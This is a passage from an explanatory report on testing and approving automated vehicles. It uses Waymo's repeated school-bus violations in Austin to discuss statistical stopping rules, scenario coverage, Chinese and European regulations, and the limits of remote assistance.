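American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. By December 2025, the Austin, Texas, school district had recorded at least 19 cases that school year of Waymo cars driving past such buses. Five came after the company said it had updated the software, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. Waymo then recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, but the violations continued. By late January 2026, the district had counted 23, as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

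On 9 November 2026, the regulator NHTSA began examining whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had installed the new software on all affected cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

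Waymo had earlier said that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week and that none of these incidents led to a collision. It also claimed to do better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year in the district, according to the CBS News report *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Comparing the two groups would require knowing how many school buses each encountered.

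The Austin figures give a rough idea of how long a road check takes. Before the update, the district recorded 14 violations in about three months, roughly one a week. If the rate stayed the same, three weeks without a violation would occur by chance only about 5 percent of the time. To show that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that level, Waymo would need 30 school weeks without a violation, which is most of a school year. Its record since March covers about 20 school weeks. That is good evidence of improvement if police still catch as many violations as before and the cars meet as many buses, but it came long after the children needed the protection.

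A laboratory test could have given an answer within days. It would have to run in closed loop, because NHTSA describes cars that slowed or stopped at first and then drove on. The system might have passed a test that only checked whether the network recognised the bus. If each simulated stop lasts a minute, a rig can run 300 in five hours, including some with the stop sign partly hidden, children crossing or other cars overtaking. Engineers could then repeat some of the stops with a real bus on a track.

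Until the new version passes, the company can keep its cars away from the situation. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when school buses carry children, but the district said Waymo refused.

### Deciding when to stop

Before release, engineers can stop testing when the upper limit on the total risk falls below the acceptance criterion. In the example with two conditions, the estimated total, including unseen failures, is 0.28 injuries per million kilometres. If the criterion is 0.4, the estimate is low enough, but its standard error is about 0.08, so the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is roughly 0.28 + 1.645 × 0.08 = 0.41. With counts as small as two and four, a more exact method would give a higher limit. The engineers therefore have to continue testing, and they should do it on the road because most of the uncertainty comes from rare encounters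 and unseen failures.

Testers need to choose the rule for passing before they see the results. If the rule requires a fixed distance without a failure, adding kilometres after a failure would give an unsafe system extra chances to pass by luck, just as repeating a rig test would.

Sequential tests let engineers check the results as they arrive. The engineers compare how well two assumed failure rates explain the results so far, and stop when the evidence for one is strong enough, so a failure doesn't force them to start again. But Betschinske and colleagues found that sequential testing rarely shortens the minimum distance. To need less distance than a fixed test with a 1 percent risk of passing a bad system, engineers would have to accept a 92 percent chance of rejecting a good one.

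The required test distance also depends on the confidence level. ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a level, but its example uses 67 percent. Raising that to 99 percent more than quadruples the distance.

Scenario-based tests have no comparable rule for when to stop. A team could stop after testing every pair of conditions on its list, but that shows only which conditions it has tried. Zhao and colleagues argue that the stopping point should depend on how much residual risk the assessors will accept, so testers need to estimate that risk even when their coverage looks complete.

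Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the 2007 Turing Award, makes a related objection to simulated mileage. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he dismissed an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident as technically meaningless. In his view, simulated miles are meaningful only if the company relates them to real driving and discloses the weather, roads and vehicle configuration. More fundamentally, he wants a coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests include every possible dangerous situation. Automated driving has no such criterion, although conventional software engineering does.

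The objection to raw mileage is sound, because ten billion simulated miles may repeat the same easy situations and contain only what somebody programmed. Complete coverage is harder to defend as a requirement. If rare situations form a heavy tail, no list will include all the dangerous ones. Zhao and colleagues point out that even in conventional software, testers can meet a coverage criterion in full and still not know the residual risk. Coverage is useful for finding gaps in a test programme, but the decision to release a car also requires an estimate of the remaining risk.

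### What the rules ask for

According to Sifakis, manufacturers in the United States usually publish their own statistics, with no clear rule on how they must prove safety, while China is writing rules and testing for compliance. Sifakis expects China's approach to slow development but to be an advantage in the long run. He is chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030.

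China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. A draft revision of the country's traffic law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic offences that occur while a car's automated system is active.

According to de Gelder and Op den Camp, the approval rules that the European Commission drafted in 2022 require Level 4 systems to be free from unreasonable risk. Manufacturers still need a method to show that their systems meet this requirement. ISO 21448 provides part of that method with its acceptance criteria and its tests of known and unknown scenarios. It also requires manufacturers to monitor the cars after release, as does the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which Werling and colleagues cite.

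The standards give little guidance on how much road driving is needed. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a newer technical specification, suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much road driving as current Level 2 systems. The usual calculation gives a far longer distance, so the suggestion is reasonable only if other evidence makes up for the shorter distance.

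### Remote helpers for what testing missed

Koopman regards the remote assistants who advise robotaxis as essential to safety, because testing and training will not catch enough of the rare situations in the foreseeable future. For the arrangement to work, four things have to go right:

- The car has to recognise that it needs help.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the call.
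- The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve it.
- The assistant must rarely make mistakes, because the car may be unable to correct them.

The last of these went wrong in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a request to a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop signs were still extended. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) reports these preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator. The car's request was appropriate, so more training on pictures of buses would not necessarily have prevented the violation.

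For perception failures, the first requirement is usually the hardest to meet. Koopman notes that neural networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. If a network misses a pedestrian, nothing prompts the car to request help. Even if the car did request it, the remote assistant might need tens of seconds to understand the scene, and the earlier example of a pedestrian 45 metres ahead left only 3.2 seconds. Remote help is therefore useful mainly when a car has already stopped or can safely wait.

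When a network fails on the rig, engineers can record whether the car would have requested help from a remote assistant and how much time was left. They can also give assistants recorded scenes with known answers and measure how often the assistants are wrong. Staffing needs a separate test, because a power cut that darkens a city's traffic lights could make hundreds of cars request help at once.
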